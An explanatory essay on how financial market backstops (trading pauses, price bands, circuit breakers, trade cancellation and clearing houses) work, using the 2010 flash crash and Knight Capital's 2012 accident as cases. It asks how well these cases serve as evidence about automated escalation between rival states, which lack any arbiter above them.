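# Market Backstops and the Limits of Trading Algorithms as Evidence About Rivalry Between States

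## Why are trading algorithms compared with rival states, and what is a backstop?

On 8 March 2022 the London Metal Exchange cancelled all of that morning's nickel trades, which the High Court (2023) valued at about $12 billion. The next day India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. *Flying Under The Radar* (Federation of American Scientists, 2022) reports that India apparently had no way to abort the flight.

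In the nickel market the exchange served as a backstop, meaning an arrangement outside the competing parties that stops, cancels or absorbs damage after something has gone wrong. Exchanges in financial markets can pause trading or void trades, and other bodies pay when a trader cannot. No body above rival states has comparable powers. This difference matters because, since the mid-2010s, writers on military AI have treated accidents among trading algorithms as a preview of what might happen once rival states hand decisions to fast automated systems. How good a preview they are depends partly on how often the programs misfire and partly on what can be done afterwards, which depends on the backstops available.

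### How a trade happens

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, such as 100 shares in a company. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, while a market order takes the best price available at that moment. Schapiro (2010) explained the trade-off to Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, when she was chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. She said that a limit order may never be filled, while a market order generally will be, but with no limit on how bad the price can be.

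A trading venue, which may be an exchange or another marketplace, matches orders to buy and sell. It keeps an order book, a list of the limit orders still waiting, with the highest bids to buy at the top of one side and the lowest offers to sell at the top of the other. Suppose buyers are waiting for 200 shares at $40.00 and another 300 at $39.90. If a market order to sell 400 shares arrives, the venue fills 200 at $40.00 and 200 at $39.90, leaving $39.90 as the best bid. A larger order would also fill bids further down the list. In 2010 the bottom of the list often held a "stub quote", a bid of perhaps one cent that a dealer had posted as a placeholder and never expected anyone to reach. On 6 May of that year, sell orders reached these bids. Schapiro told Congress that one company's shares opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40.

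A trading algorithm is a program that chooses which orders to send, when, where and at what price, without a person approving each one. Some algorithms cut a big sale into small pieces. Others engage in high-frequency trading, which has no universal or legal definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) notes, but generally means computers executing trades within microseconds or milliseconds. By Schapiro's account, a single high-frequency trading firm could make more than a million trades in a day, and some exchanges responded to orders in under a millisecond. The legal scholars Rauterberg and Mahoney describe how computers mostly replaced the trading floor and the telephone, while trading spread across many venues. The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed shares fell from 79 per cent in 2005 to 25 per cent in 2009.

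A match in the order book creates two promises, one to deliver the shares and one to pay for them. Clearing comes next. The CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines it in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* as transmitting, reconciling and sometimes confirming transactions before settlement. It may include netting, which offsets obligations against each other, so a firm that has bought 500 shares and sold 450 of the same shares during the day only has to receive 50. Settlement is the handover of shares and money. The law defines when it becomes final, after which the transfer is irrevocable. American shares now settle one business day after the trade, down from three in 2010.

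One side of a trade may go bankrupt between the promise and the handover. A clearing house guards against this by becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so each trader has a claim on the clearing house instead of on a stranger. (The CPMI's stricter name for a body with this role is a central counterparty.) To afford this guarantee, the clearing house collects margin, money that traders deposit in advance to cover their possible losses.

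### Why students of conflict look at markets

Paul Scharre made the comparison with some care in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Scharre, a former US Army Ranger then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted an example of autonomous systems that compete at speeds beyond human reaction. He used the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices fell very fast and largely recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares, already down on the day, lost another 573 points in five minutes and then regained 543 in about a minute and a half.

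Several features of that afternoon would recur between militaries. Trading firms do not share their code with competitors, so nobody can test beforehand how the programs will behave together. Rivals can exploit a program that behaves predictably. People also supervise the programs very little, and Scharre compares them to an inattentive driver in an autonomous car on the highway, who has a steering wheel but is effectively a passenger.

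Scharre defines the damage potential of an autonomous system as the harm it could do before a human operator can correct a failure. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. A program that fires missiles wrongly for a minute may do far more harm than one that misprices books for a day. In trading, the owner of a faulty program is often too slow to correct it, and someone outside the firm does so instead.

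Markets are also attractive as evidence because they keep records. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that, for their first report on the crash, American regulators gathered price, time and volume data on more than 19 billion shares, and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities on each exchange at every millisecond of the day. They published that report within two weeks. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) from the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, lists a fuller set of findings that followed in September. Armed forces publish nothing comparable about encounters between their automated systems.

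Even with this record, the cause remained disputed. The regulators traced the crash to one large automated sale, but Scharre recounts that in 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and that a senior CFTC official held the trader's conduct at least partly responsible. Crashes can also happen without computers. Schapiro reminded Congress that American shares fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987, when a single venue with human dealers dominated the market. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some kinds may make a period of stress worse. The flash crash is therefore good evidence that interacting programs can deepen a fall faster than people can respond, but weaker evidence that they start such falls.

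The feared military counterpart is called a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* used the term in 2015, and Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* used it in 2018.

### The missing arbiter

Scharre wrote that stock markets have external regulators who can enforce stabilising measures such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a price moves by a set amount, but that in war there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'" if a conflict begins to spiral. He concluded that militaries would have to build their own fail-safes. That is sensible advice, but such a fail-safe is not a backstop, because it restrains only the side that installed it, and only for as long as that side is willing to be restrained when its enemy may not be.

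Theorists of international relations call the condition Scharre describes anarchy, by which they mean the absence of an authority over states, not disorder. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gave the idea its standard form, contrasted anarchy with the hierarchy inside a state, where some offices have the authority to command and others have the duty to obey. States have no such hierarchy among them, so each must look after itself, which Waltz called self-help. For Waltz, the two systems differ in what they have organised for dealing with force, not in how much violence they see. Anarchy can be peaceful for long stretches, and life under a government can be very bloody, as civil wars show. But a citizen under attack can appeal to public agencies whose job is to respond, while a state has to rely on itself and any friends willing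 to help.

A trader is in the same position as a citizen. The exchange's rules bind everyone who trades there, a regulator supervises the exchange, and courts have authority over both, so the hedge funds and trading firms that objected to the nickel cancellation could sue. States also have international courts and councils, and often comply with them. But in Waltz's view, any authority these bodies have depends on the power of the states that support them, so it tends to fail when a powerful state needs restraining.

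### Four protections

An outside authority protects traders in four ways, one of which is temporarily halting trading. A comparison with states has to cover all four.

A central venue is a single marketplace that handles all orders in a product, so its operator can halt them all. American shares do not have one. Congress decided in 1975 that competing venues, linked by technology, would serve investors better than a single dominant one. Halts across the whole stock market work there because all the venues have agreed to stop when one exchange's rule requires a halt. This is somewhat relevant to states because it shows that a common halt can rest on agreement among rivals, although these rivals all answer to the same regulator.

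The second protection is the power to cancel trades. Officials at a venue can declare an executed trade void, or "bust" it, and both traders must comply under rules they accepted beforehand. The third protection is the clearing house, which keeps one trader's failure from ruining everyone who dealt with that trader. It matters most when nobody halts the market or cancels trades.

The last protection, which nobody designed, is that losses in a market are largely recoverable. After a bad trade, the shares and money still exist in somebody's account. The power to cancel trades depends heavily on this, since an official can order shares returned only if they still exist.

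### Stopping, voiding and making good

People often say that a market accident is reversible and that an act of war is not. The word covers three different operations.

Stopping an action prevents more of it, so a trading halt at 2:45 doesn't help an investor who sold at 2:44. Voiding an action cancels its legal effect, so the law treats the sale as if it never took place. Making good the damage leaves the injured party as well off as before, either by returning what they lost or by paying them for it.

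Voiding a trade can repair one party's loss but create a loss for another. Suppose that during a crash a trader buys 100 shares at $10 and resells them a minute later at $25. The price then recovers to $40. Officials void the purchase, because $10 was absurdly low, but let the resale stand. The trader gets back the $1,000 but must spend $4,000 to replace the shares, which brought in only $2,500 when resold. The original seller is made whole, while the trader's $1,500 profit becomes a $1,500 loss. Schapiro warned Congress of losses to such buyers, who had accepted the risk of a meltdown but received no reward for it if officials cancelled their trades.

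The differences between the three operations are even clearer with a missile. Its owners can stop it in flight if they have built in a means of destroying it. Once it lands, no authority can void the strike, because a ruling cannot undo an explosion. A government can still make good some of the damage, for example by paying to rebuild a house.

### Transfer loss and destructive loss

How much of a loss can be reversed depends on where the lost value went. When a $40 share sells for a cent, the seller loses $39.99 and the buyer gains $39.99. This is a transfer loss, meaning that one party's loss is another's gain, and returning the share to the seller and the cent to the buyer reverses it.

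Suppose a bomb destroys a factory worth $40 million. The owner has lost $40 million, and nobody else has gained the factory. The attacker may have gained something, such as a military advantage, but it cannot give that to the owner. This is a destructive loss. Compensation changes who bears the loss but does not reduce the total. If the attacker pays an amount *c*, the owner's loss falls to $40 million minus *c* and the attacker's rises to *c*, so the sum is still $40 million for any *c*. When people are killed, payment cannot fully shift the loss to the attacker.

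Markets and wars can each cause both kinds of loss. A state can return a ship it has seized or unfreeze a bank account. A market crash can bankrupt a firm and scatter its staff, and cancelling the trades a month later will not restore the firm. Still, most of the loss in a trading accident is money changing hands, while war routinely causes destruction.

The absence of an arbiter and the nature of the damage are therefore two separate problems. Even if every state obeyed a court, the court could not undo the destruction of the factory, only decide who pays for it. And a trader whose counterparty has vanished with the money, beyond the reach of any court, recovers nothing even though the loss is a pure transfer.

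## How does an exchange stop a runaway market?

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The flash crash started in futures, which are contracts to trade something on a later date at a price agreed today. The E-mini S&P 500 is a future that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices. It trades on one electronic platform in Chicago, owned by the exchange company CME Group, so CME was a central venue for this contract.

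Share prices had already been falling that day on worries about Greek debt. At about 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. According to the regulators' final report of September 2010, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. It would therefore sell faster whenever the market got busier, even if the extra volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth. Volume did rise, from 73,880 contracts in the five minutes starting at 2:30 to 247,653 in the five minutes starting at 2:40, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010).

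By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, and buyers were leaving. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that at about that time the gap between the best bid and the best offer widened significantly and some active traders partially withdrew. At 2:45:28 the bids remaining in the order book totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the quantity at the start of the day. CME accepted single orders of up to 2,000 contracts, so one large order could have used up every bid.

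At 2:45:28 the E-mini touched 1,056 points, its low for the day, and CME's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The CFTC and SEC found that the big seller kept selling until about 2:51, while the price recovered. It therefore sold more than half of its 75,000 contracts after the market had stopped falling. The price recovered because more people and programs had become willing to buy.

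### How a pause works

CME calls the feature that paused the E-mini stop logic, after the stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. When the price reaches that level, the instruction usually becomes a market order. If bids are scarce, the sale pushes the price down to the level another investor has chosen, which sets off another sale, and so on. CME's software checks for such a chain before it happens. In 2010, the software stopped matching orders if the waiting stop-loss orders would have moved the E-mini more than six points, or a little over half a per cent.

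During the pause, traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders, but no trades could take place. Suppose that bids for 1,000 contracts remain, spread over 20 points, when orders to sell 1,000 arrive. If the exchange matches them at once, the sales use up every bid and the price drops 20 points. If it waits five seconds and bids for another 3,000 contracts arrive close to the last price, the same sales hardly move the price.

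Whether bids arrive during a halt depends on why they were missing. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare some market falls to bank runs, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. A trader may think a share is worth $40 and still refuse to pay $38 if the price looks likely to fall to $35 a second later. During a halt, the trader can look for news, check that the prices on the screen are real and watch other bids collect. But if the price is falling because the companies really are worth less, the fall should continue after the halt.

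The length of a halt determines who can respond to it. Five seconds is long enough for a program to recalculate its orders but hardly long enough for a person to read a headline. The CFTC and SEC hoped that pauses in individual shares would bring in both human and automated buyers, so the American rules for shares halt trading for minutes.

The market's turn at 2:45:28 is impressive evidence for the pause, but it is a single case, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause. CME's software had paused the E-mini several times in the autumn of 2008, but those pauses did not end that year's long fall in share prices, which had deeper causes.

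### One venue and many

Shares had no central trading venue that afternoon. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own protection, the "liquidity replenishment point". When a share's price moved too quickly, the NYSE slowed its own trading in that share for a time so that more buyers or sellers could come in. Other venues could continue at full speed, and traders who wanted to sell immediately could send their orders there.

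CME Group blamed this mismatch for much of the damage. It gave the times for three well-known companies, converted here to New York time:

| Share | NYSE slowed trading | Lowest price | Time of lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | 2:45:47 |

Futures prices had begun to recover at 2:45:28. Accenture's shares fell to one cent almost two and a half minutes later, after the NYSE had slowed trading in them. According to CME, orders that the NYSE would have held back went to venues with fewer buyers and pushed the price down there.

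CME had an interest in giving this account. It published the account four days after the crash, when Congress and the regulators were asking whose market had failed, and concluded that futures had been "a moderating factor". Some of its evidence doesn't support the account. By CME's own times, 3M hit its low nearly five minutes before the NYSE slowed trading in it, so the slow-down cannot have caused that fall. CME also described its order book as deep and resilient at the height of the crisis, but according to the final official report, the bids had almost vanished. And CME saw no undue concentration of activity among its traders, but the regulators later traced the crash to one very large seller in its market.

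The official report by the CFTC and SEC was more careful, listing the slow-downs as one hypothesis among several. It reported that critics thought the slow-downs had drained buyers from the market by diverting orders, while defenders thought they had attracted new buyers who absorbed some of the selling. Other possible causes in the report included chains of stop-loss orders and a "self-help" rule, which lets one exchange stop sending orders to another that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Two exchanges had invoked this rule against NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the NYSE, shortly before 2:40.

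About 86 per cent of securities fell by less than 10 per cent from their 2:40 price. That evening the exchanges cancelled trades in securities that had fallen by 60 per cent or more. About 70 per cent of those securities were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a share. Almost all such funds had their main listing on NYSE Arca, so slow-downs on the NYSE itself are a poor explanation for their collapse.

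The day is also hard to use as a test of centralisation because the E-mini was one of the most actively traded products in the world, while many of the shares and funds that collapsed had far fewer buyers to begin with. The E-mini might have recovered quickly even if it had traded on several venues. An exchange-traded fund that follows the same index and trades on many venues began to recover at almost the same moment as the E-mini without being paused, though its recovery was rougher. Traders who deal in both products keep their prices close together, so the pause in Chicago probably helped the fund as well.

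But the case for centralisation does not depend on all of CME's account being correct. Accenture shares could trade at a cent only because some venue was still matching orders for them. If every venue had stopped when the NYSE slowed down, that sale could not have happened at that moment, whatever had started the fall.

One exchange can do little to stop trading by itself. The NYSE suspended trading on 8 July 2015, a quieter day, but the SEC (2016) found that total volume in NYSE-listed shares was well within its normal daily range because trading on other venues rose.

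### The American rules today

After the crash, the exchanges wrote a common rule for individual shares, called limit up-limit down. They filed it with the SEC in April 2011, and the SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019. The NYSE retired its own slow-downs to make way for the common rule, which applied on every exchange. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* reports that the NYSE still believed in its slow-downs and had long used them as a selling point.

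Limit up-limit down sets a band around each share's recent price and forbids trades outside it. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains the calculation. The reference price is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For a share above $3, the band extends 5 per cent either side of the reference price if the company belongs to one of two indexes of larger companies, and 10 per cent for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and many of the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day. If a large company's reference price is $40, no venue may trade its shares below $38, so a stray sell order cannot be filled at a bid of one cent.

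A 15-second countdown starts when sellers are offering shares at $38 and nobody will buy them. Unless buyers take those shares or the sellers withdraw their offers in that time, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Shares entered this 15-second state 97,195 times in 2025, but only 10,763 of these episodes led to a pause. Pauses still rose 22.5 per cent from 2024, and the median trading day had 37. A fall can continue after a pause, because the reference price moves with the market. The bands therefore slow a fall and prevent trades at absurd prices, but they don't set a minimum price for the day.

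A separate rule covers the whole market. It measures the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close, and NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the three thresholds:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Halt | When it can begin |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
| 13 per cent | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. |
| 20 per cent | Rest of the day | Any time |

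The 7 per cent halt can happen only once a day. If the market keeps falling after it reopens, trading does not stop again until the fall reaches 13 per cent. During the halt, investors can cancel orders and enter many kinds of new ones on the exchange that lists the share. That exchange then holds an auction, which combines the waiting orders to set a single reopening price. On the NYSE a human dealer may run the auction if conditions call for it, so some shares reopen later than others.

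These rules are still in force. The SEC made the market-wide breaker permanent in March 2022 through its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). In *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026), NYSE Regulation reminded trading firms of an industry-wide test on 11 April 2026. Certain firms must take part in at least one such test a year.

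Longer trading hours have required a new set of protections. *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that major American exchanges began trading through the night on 6 December 2026 and now close for only an hour each weekday. They wanted to serve investors in other time zones and, according to Arnold & Porter (2026), to compete with platforms that trade digital assets around the clock. Few people trade at night so far. Overnight dealing through brokers and banks made up 0.8 per cent of all trading in the second quarter of 2026.

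The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., with the same starting date. The bands are set from two prices, the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., and unlike the daytime bands, they stay fixed all night. The lower limit is 20 per cent below the smaller price, and the upper limit is 20 per cent above the larger. A share that closed at $100 and then last traded at $95 can therefore move between $76 and $120 overnight. Very cheap shares and funds that use borrowing have wider limits.

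Trading in a share also does not pause automatically when the price reaches an overnight limit. The exchange that lists the share may order a halt, but the halt lasts for the rest of the night. A five-minute pause in the middle of the night might not attract any new traders. The SEC reasoned that trading could resume in a later session, when more buyers and sellers were likely to be present.

The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. because companies often publish results before the market opens, and the exchanges wanted prices to respond freely. The daytime bands don't start until 9:30. Between those hours, neither kind of band limits a share's price, so it can move sharply.

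### When a halt makes things worse

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and abandoned it within days. A fall of 5 per cent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On 4 January and again on 7 January, the market fell 5 per cent, trading paused, and the loss reached 7 per cent within minutes of trading resuming.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied those two days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and concluded that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed the process by which prices absorb news, adding to volatility and speculation. They cite unequal information and a shortage of willing counterparties as influences on behaviour near the threshold, in a market where individual investors dominate trading. Two days are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show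 that a circuit breaker can fail in the conditions it was built for.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known explanation of why traders would rush to sell as a halt approaches. It uses a mathematical model of a market in which investors know the threshold and plan for it. While the market is open, an investor who has borrowed money to buy shares can sell some of them as prices fall to keep the debt under control. The investor can't sell during a halt, and the price may be much lower when trading resumes, so it is safer to sell before the halt begins. Other borrowers face the same problem, and their sales push the price closer to the threshold, which gives everyone else more reason to sell quickly.

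Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model, as the market approaches the breaker, volatility rises sharply, trading surges, and large falls become more likely than large rises. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) had already found, in an earlier draft, that simply having a breaker makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. They also found that market data supported the model's predictions.

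According to a later abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can leave investors better or worse off, depending on why they trade. If they are mostly sharing risk, for example by selling shares they can no longer afford to hold, closing the market blocks useful trades. If they are mostly speculating on mistaken beliefs, closing it can stop them from harming themselves. A regulator would need to know which kind of trading dominates in a panic, which is hard to observe.

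The choice of trigger matters too. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* describes another model in which the price drifts towards a known threshold, and proposes basing halts on volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect. CME's stop logic may have a similar advantage. It depends on stop-loss orders that other traders cannot see, so they don't know what price would trigger a pause, and a pause of five seconds gives them little reason to rush to trade before it. This may be why a pause worked well in Chicago in 2010 and a longer halt worked badly in China, though the two markets differed in many other ways.

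The American circuit breaker had its first serious test under the current thresholds in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. On three of those days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. On the 16th it closed almost 12 per cent down, but it never reached the next threshold, a fall of 13 per cent. The steep falls of April 2025 did not reach even the 7 per cent threshold.

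A working group of exchanges and trading firms examined the four halts and reported in 2021 that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped design and run the system, so they were not impartial. They also had no comparable stock market that went through the pandemic without halts to use as a comparison. Hui Chen, who helped develop the magnet-effect model, asked in an article by MIT Sloan, the business school where he teaches, whether so many pauses were necessary when the market was absorbing a major fundamental shock.

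These cases roughly fit the bank-run comparison. In May 2010 prices fell because buyers briefly disappeared, and rebounded once buyers returned. In March 2020 investors were learning that much of the economy was about to close. The fifteen-minute halts gave them time to think, but they still had good reason to keep selling. The evidence therefore supports halts much more strongly as a remedy for a temporary shortage of buyers than as a way to limit a fall caused by real news.

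### What a halt requires

A runaway market can be stopped only if someone can impose rules on everyone who could keep trading. CME could do this for E-mini futures in 2010, but nobody could do it for Accenture shares. A single marketplace makes this easier but is not essential. Seventeen competing exchanges and the body that oversees American brokers now operate the limit up-limit down plan. They proposed the overnight bands, but the SEC's approval made them mandatory for every venue open at night, including private venues outside the group. CME Group also had a policy of halting its share-index futures whenever the NYSE declared a market-wide halt, so traders could not move from shares to futures.

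The parties also need to agree in advance on how to measure trouble. American venues use preset measures, so they do not have to debate during a crash whether prices have fallen too far. Two data processors calculate the daytime price bands from reported trades and distribute them, and the market-wide rule uses a public index. An agreed measure can still be badly set. In May 2010 the market-wide breaker required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, but the Dow fell only about 9 per cent at its worst, so the breaker never operated. China's threshold was too low and stopped the market twice in four days.

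Finally, venues and traders must not be able to profit from ignoring the halt. A venue that stays open while its rivals stop can take their customers, as other venues did when the NYSE suspended trading in 2015. A trader who can still sell has a similar advantage over those who are waiting. If enough people expect others to keep trading, even those who would prefer a general pause have reason not to wait. The present rules remove much of this incentive by requiring every venue to block trades outside the bands. When a market-wide halt begins, the NYSE also closes its options markets, and any options trade made after the trigger is void. This prevents traders from profiting on late orders, provided that the exchange has the power to cancel completed trades.

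## Who can cancel a trade, and when do they refuse?

### Whose decision it is

After a market accident, the exchange usually cancels the trades, under rules that the regulator has approved. Each American stock exchange decides whether to cancel trades made on its own system, and FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, decides on trades made elsewhere. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, officials generally follow an exchange that has cancelled similar trades. If several exchanges had such trades and any of them let one stand, FINRA also lets the trades it is reviewing stand.

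Governments decide what powers an exchange must have. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Real-time market monitoring* requires futures exchanges to be able to cancel or reprice trades, under clear, public standards, when a malfunction or a mistaken order disrupts the market. British law is broader and requires an exchange to be able to cancel any transaction "in exceptional cases", whether or not anybody made a mistake.

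These decisions bind traders because the traders agreed to the rules beforehand. In *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange*, a case about the nickel market, High Court judges Swift and Bright (2023) pointed out that the exchange's rules are not legislation and have force only through contracts. Members accept the rules when they join and must write them into their contracts with clients. So a hedge fund that has never dealt directly with the exchange has still agreed that an official there may cancel its trades.

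### The line drawn in May 2010

On the evening of the flash crash, the exchanges and FINRA decided to cancel trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from the 2:40 p.m. price. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40. An investor who then sold 1,000 shares at $15.60, or 61 per cent down, got them back when the trade was cancelled and lost nothing. Another who sold 1,000 at $16.40, or 59 per cent down, lost $23,600 despite getting a better price, because that trade stood.

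Any cut-off produces pairs like this. The more serious complaint was that nobody had known the cut-off in advance. Traders told the regulators that the exchanges had picked 60 per cent afterwards, by a process outsiders could not follow. A firm that has already resold its shares can lose money if officials cancel the original purchase. If it cannot predict which purchases will be cancelled, it has good reason to stop buying when buyers are most needed.

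The exchanges responded by setting the cancellation threshold in advance. Nasdaq's proposal, published in the Federal Register (2010) that June, included a separate rule for events affecting 20 or more securities. In September the SEC approved new cancellation rules, which left officials much less freedom to depart from the thresholds. Under these rules, the threshold for an event of that size was 30 per cent.

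### Why Chicago cancelled nothing

CME cancelled no trades in stock-index futures on 6 May, and CME Group reported that nobody had disputed one. Under its rules, officials could review a trade only if its price fell outside a "no-bust range" around the current market price. For the E-mini, the range was six points either way. With the market at 1,100, a mistaken sale at 1,095 would stand, but one at 1,090 could be reviewed.

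The five-second pause used the same six-point limit. CME's software also rejected any order to sell more than 12 points below the last price, or to buy more than 12 points above it. So although the E-mini fell a long way that afternoon, each trade was close in price to the one before.

CME Group now calls this the non-reviewable range, and its rules prohibit claims for losses on mistaken trades within it. For trades outside the range, CME usually changes the price. Suppose a trader sells a contract at 1,050 by mistake when the market is at 1,100. If CME moves the price to 1,094, the seller loses 6 points instead of 50, and the buyer keeps the contract. Cancelling the trade would take away a contract that the buyer had reason to think it owned and may have been using to offset another risk.

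### Knight Capital

The 30 per cent threshold had its hardest test on 1 August 2012. That morning, a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, began sending unintended orders. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to code called Power Peg. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Power Peg had once done this job. It counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counting function to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

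In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had formerly switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and no second technician checked the work.

When customers' orders arrived with the flag set, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending more orders. Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies and funds. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

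Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

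Knight asked for the trades to be cancelled. They were plainly a mistake, but cancellation depended on price, and in most of the shares the price had stayed within 30 per cent. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 securities, and Schapiro, still the SEC's chairman, refused to make an exception for the rest. According to the SEC, the price moved by more than 10 per cent in 37 of the shares while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so most of these disruptions fell short of the threshold for cancellation.

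The refusal was harsh but defensible. Most of the people on the other side had traded at believable prices and could not have known that a faulty program had sent the orders. Many would have resold the shares or bought others in reliance on those trades, so voiding 4 million trades would have spread losses among firms that had done nothing wrong. The regulators had also adopted the fixed threshold two years earlier so that traders could rely on it in a crisis.

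The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that Knight's loss of more than $460 million had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Investors rescued it with $400 million within days, and the following year it merged with the trading firm GETCO. Most of the lost money had gone to other traders, so this was a transfer loss. An authority could have ordered the money returned but chose not to.

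The SEC (2013) then fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under a rule that makes brokers control the risks of their direct access to exchanges. The SEC found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those coming in. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop the router. Staff also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

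### The American rule today

Exchanges now cancel even fewer trades during the day. The price bands described earlier, which came into use after Knight's accident, prevent trades at extreme prices. In 2022 the SEC approved a rule change at one of the exchanges run by Cboe, and the others followed. According to Nasdaq's notice in the Federal Register (2022), traders had long wanted assurance that a trade inside the bands would stand. Trades made inside the bands between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. now almost always stand.

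The exceptions mostly concern failures of the bands. Officials can review a trade if the bands didn't cover it, or if a technical fault let it through. They can also step in when the bands were based on the wrong starting price. Suppose a company merges every ten of its $5 shares into one, so each new share should be worth about $50. If trading opens at $5 by mistake, the computer will set bands of $4.50 to $5.50, and every trade inside them will be at about a tenth of the right price. Officials can correct the starting price to $50 and cancel those trades.

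Outside regular hours, the older method still applies. An official compares the disputed trade with a reference price, normally the last sale on any venue before it. Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022) sets the distance at which a trade becomes "clearly erroneous":

| Type of case | Distance from the reference price |
|---|---|
| Share at $25 or less | 20 per cent |
| Share above $25 and up to $50 | 10 per cent |
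| Share above $50 | 6 per cent |
| Event affecting 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10 per cent |
| Event affecting 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30 per cent |

If a share last traded at $40, officials can cancel a sale at $36 but not one at $36.50. In the largest events, the last sale price may already reflect a crash, so the exchanges agree on an earlier price to measure from. A loose standard suits these events because thousands of traders need to know quickly whether their trades will be canceled.

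A trader normally has 30 minutes from the trade to file a written complaint. Nasdaq then notifies the other side and usually decides within another 30 minutes, though it has until regular trading opens the next day. The loser can appeal. In a case involving only a few securities, Nasdaq can also consider factors such as recent news about the company, since a price that looks like a mistake may be a response to a takeover bid. Traders who file more than two unsuccessful complaints in a month pay $250 for each additional one.

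These rules matter most in the hours without price bands, such as the early morning. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026) approved Nasdaq's plan for 23-hour trading and keeps the same protections for the night session.

### Cancelling by agreement

The two sides of a trade can also agree to cancel it. Nikolova (2026), in *Cboe to launch self-service Mutual Adjust/Bust tool in Customer Web Portal*, reported that Cboe would let members of its options exchanges do this online from 28 September 2026. One firm submits a request to cancel a trade or change its price, the other approves it, and neither has to contact Cboe's trading desk.

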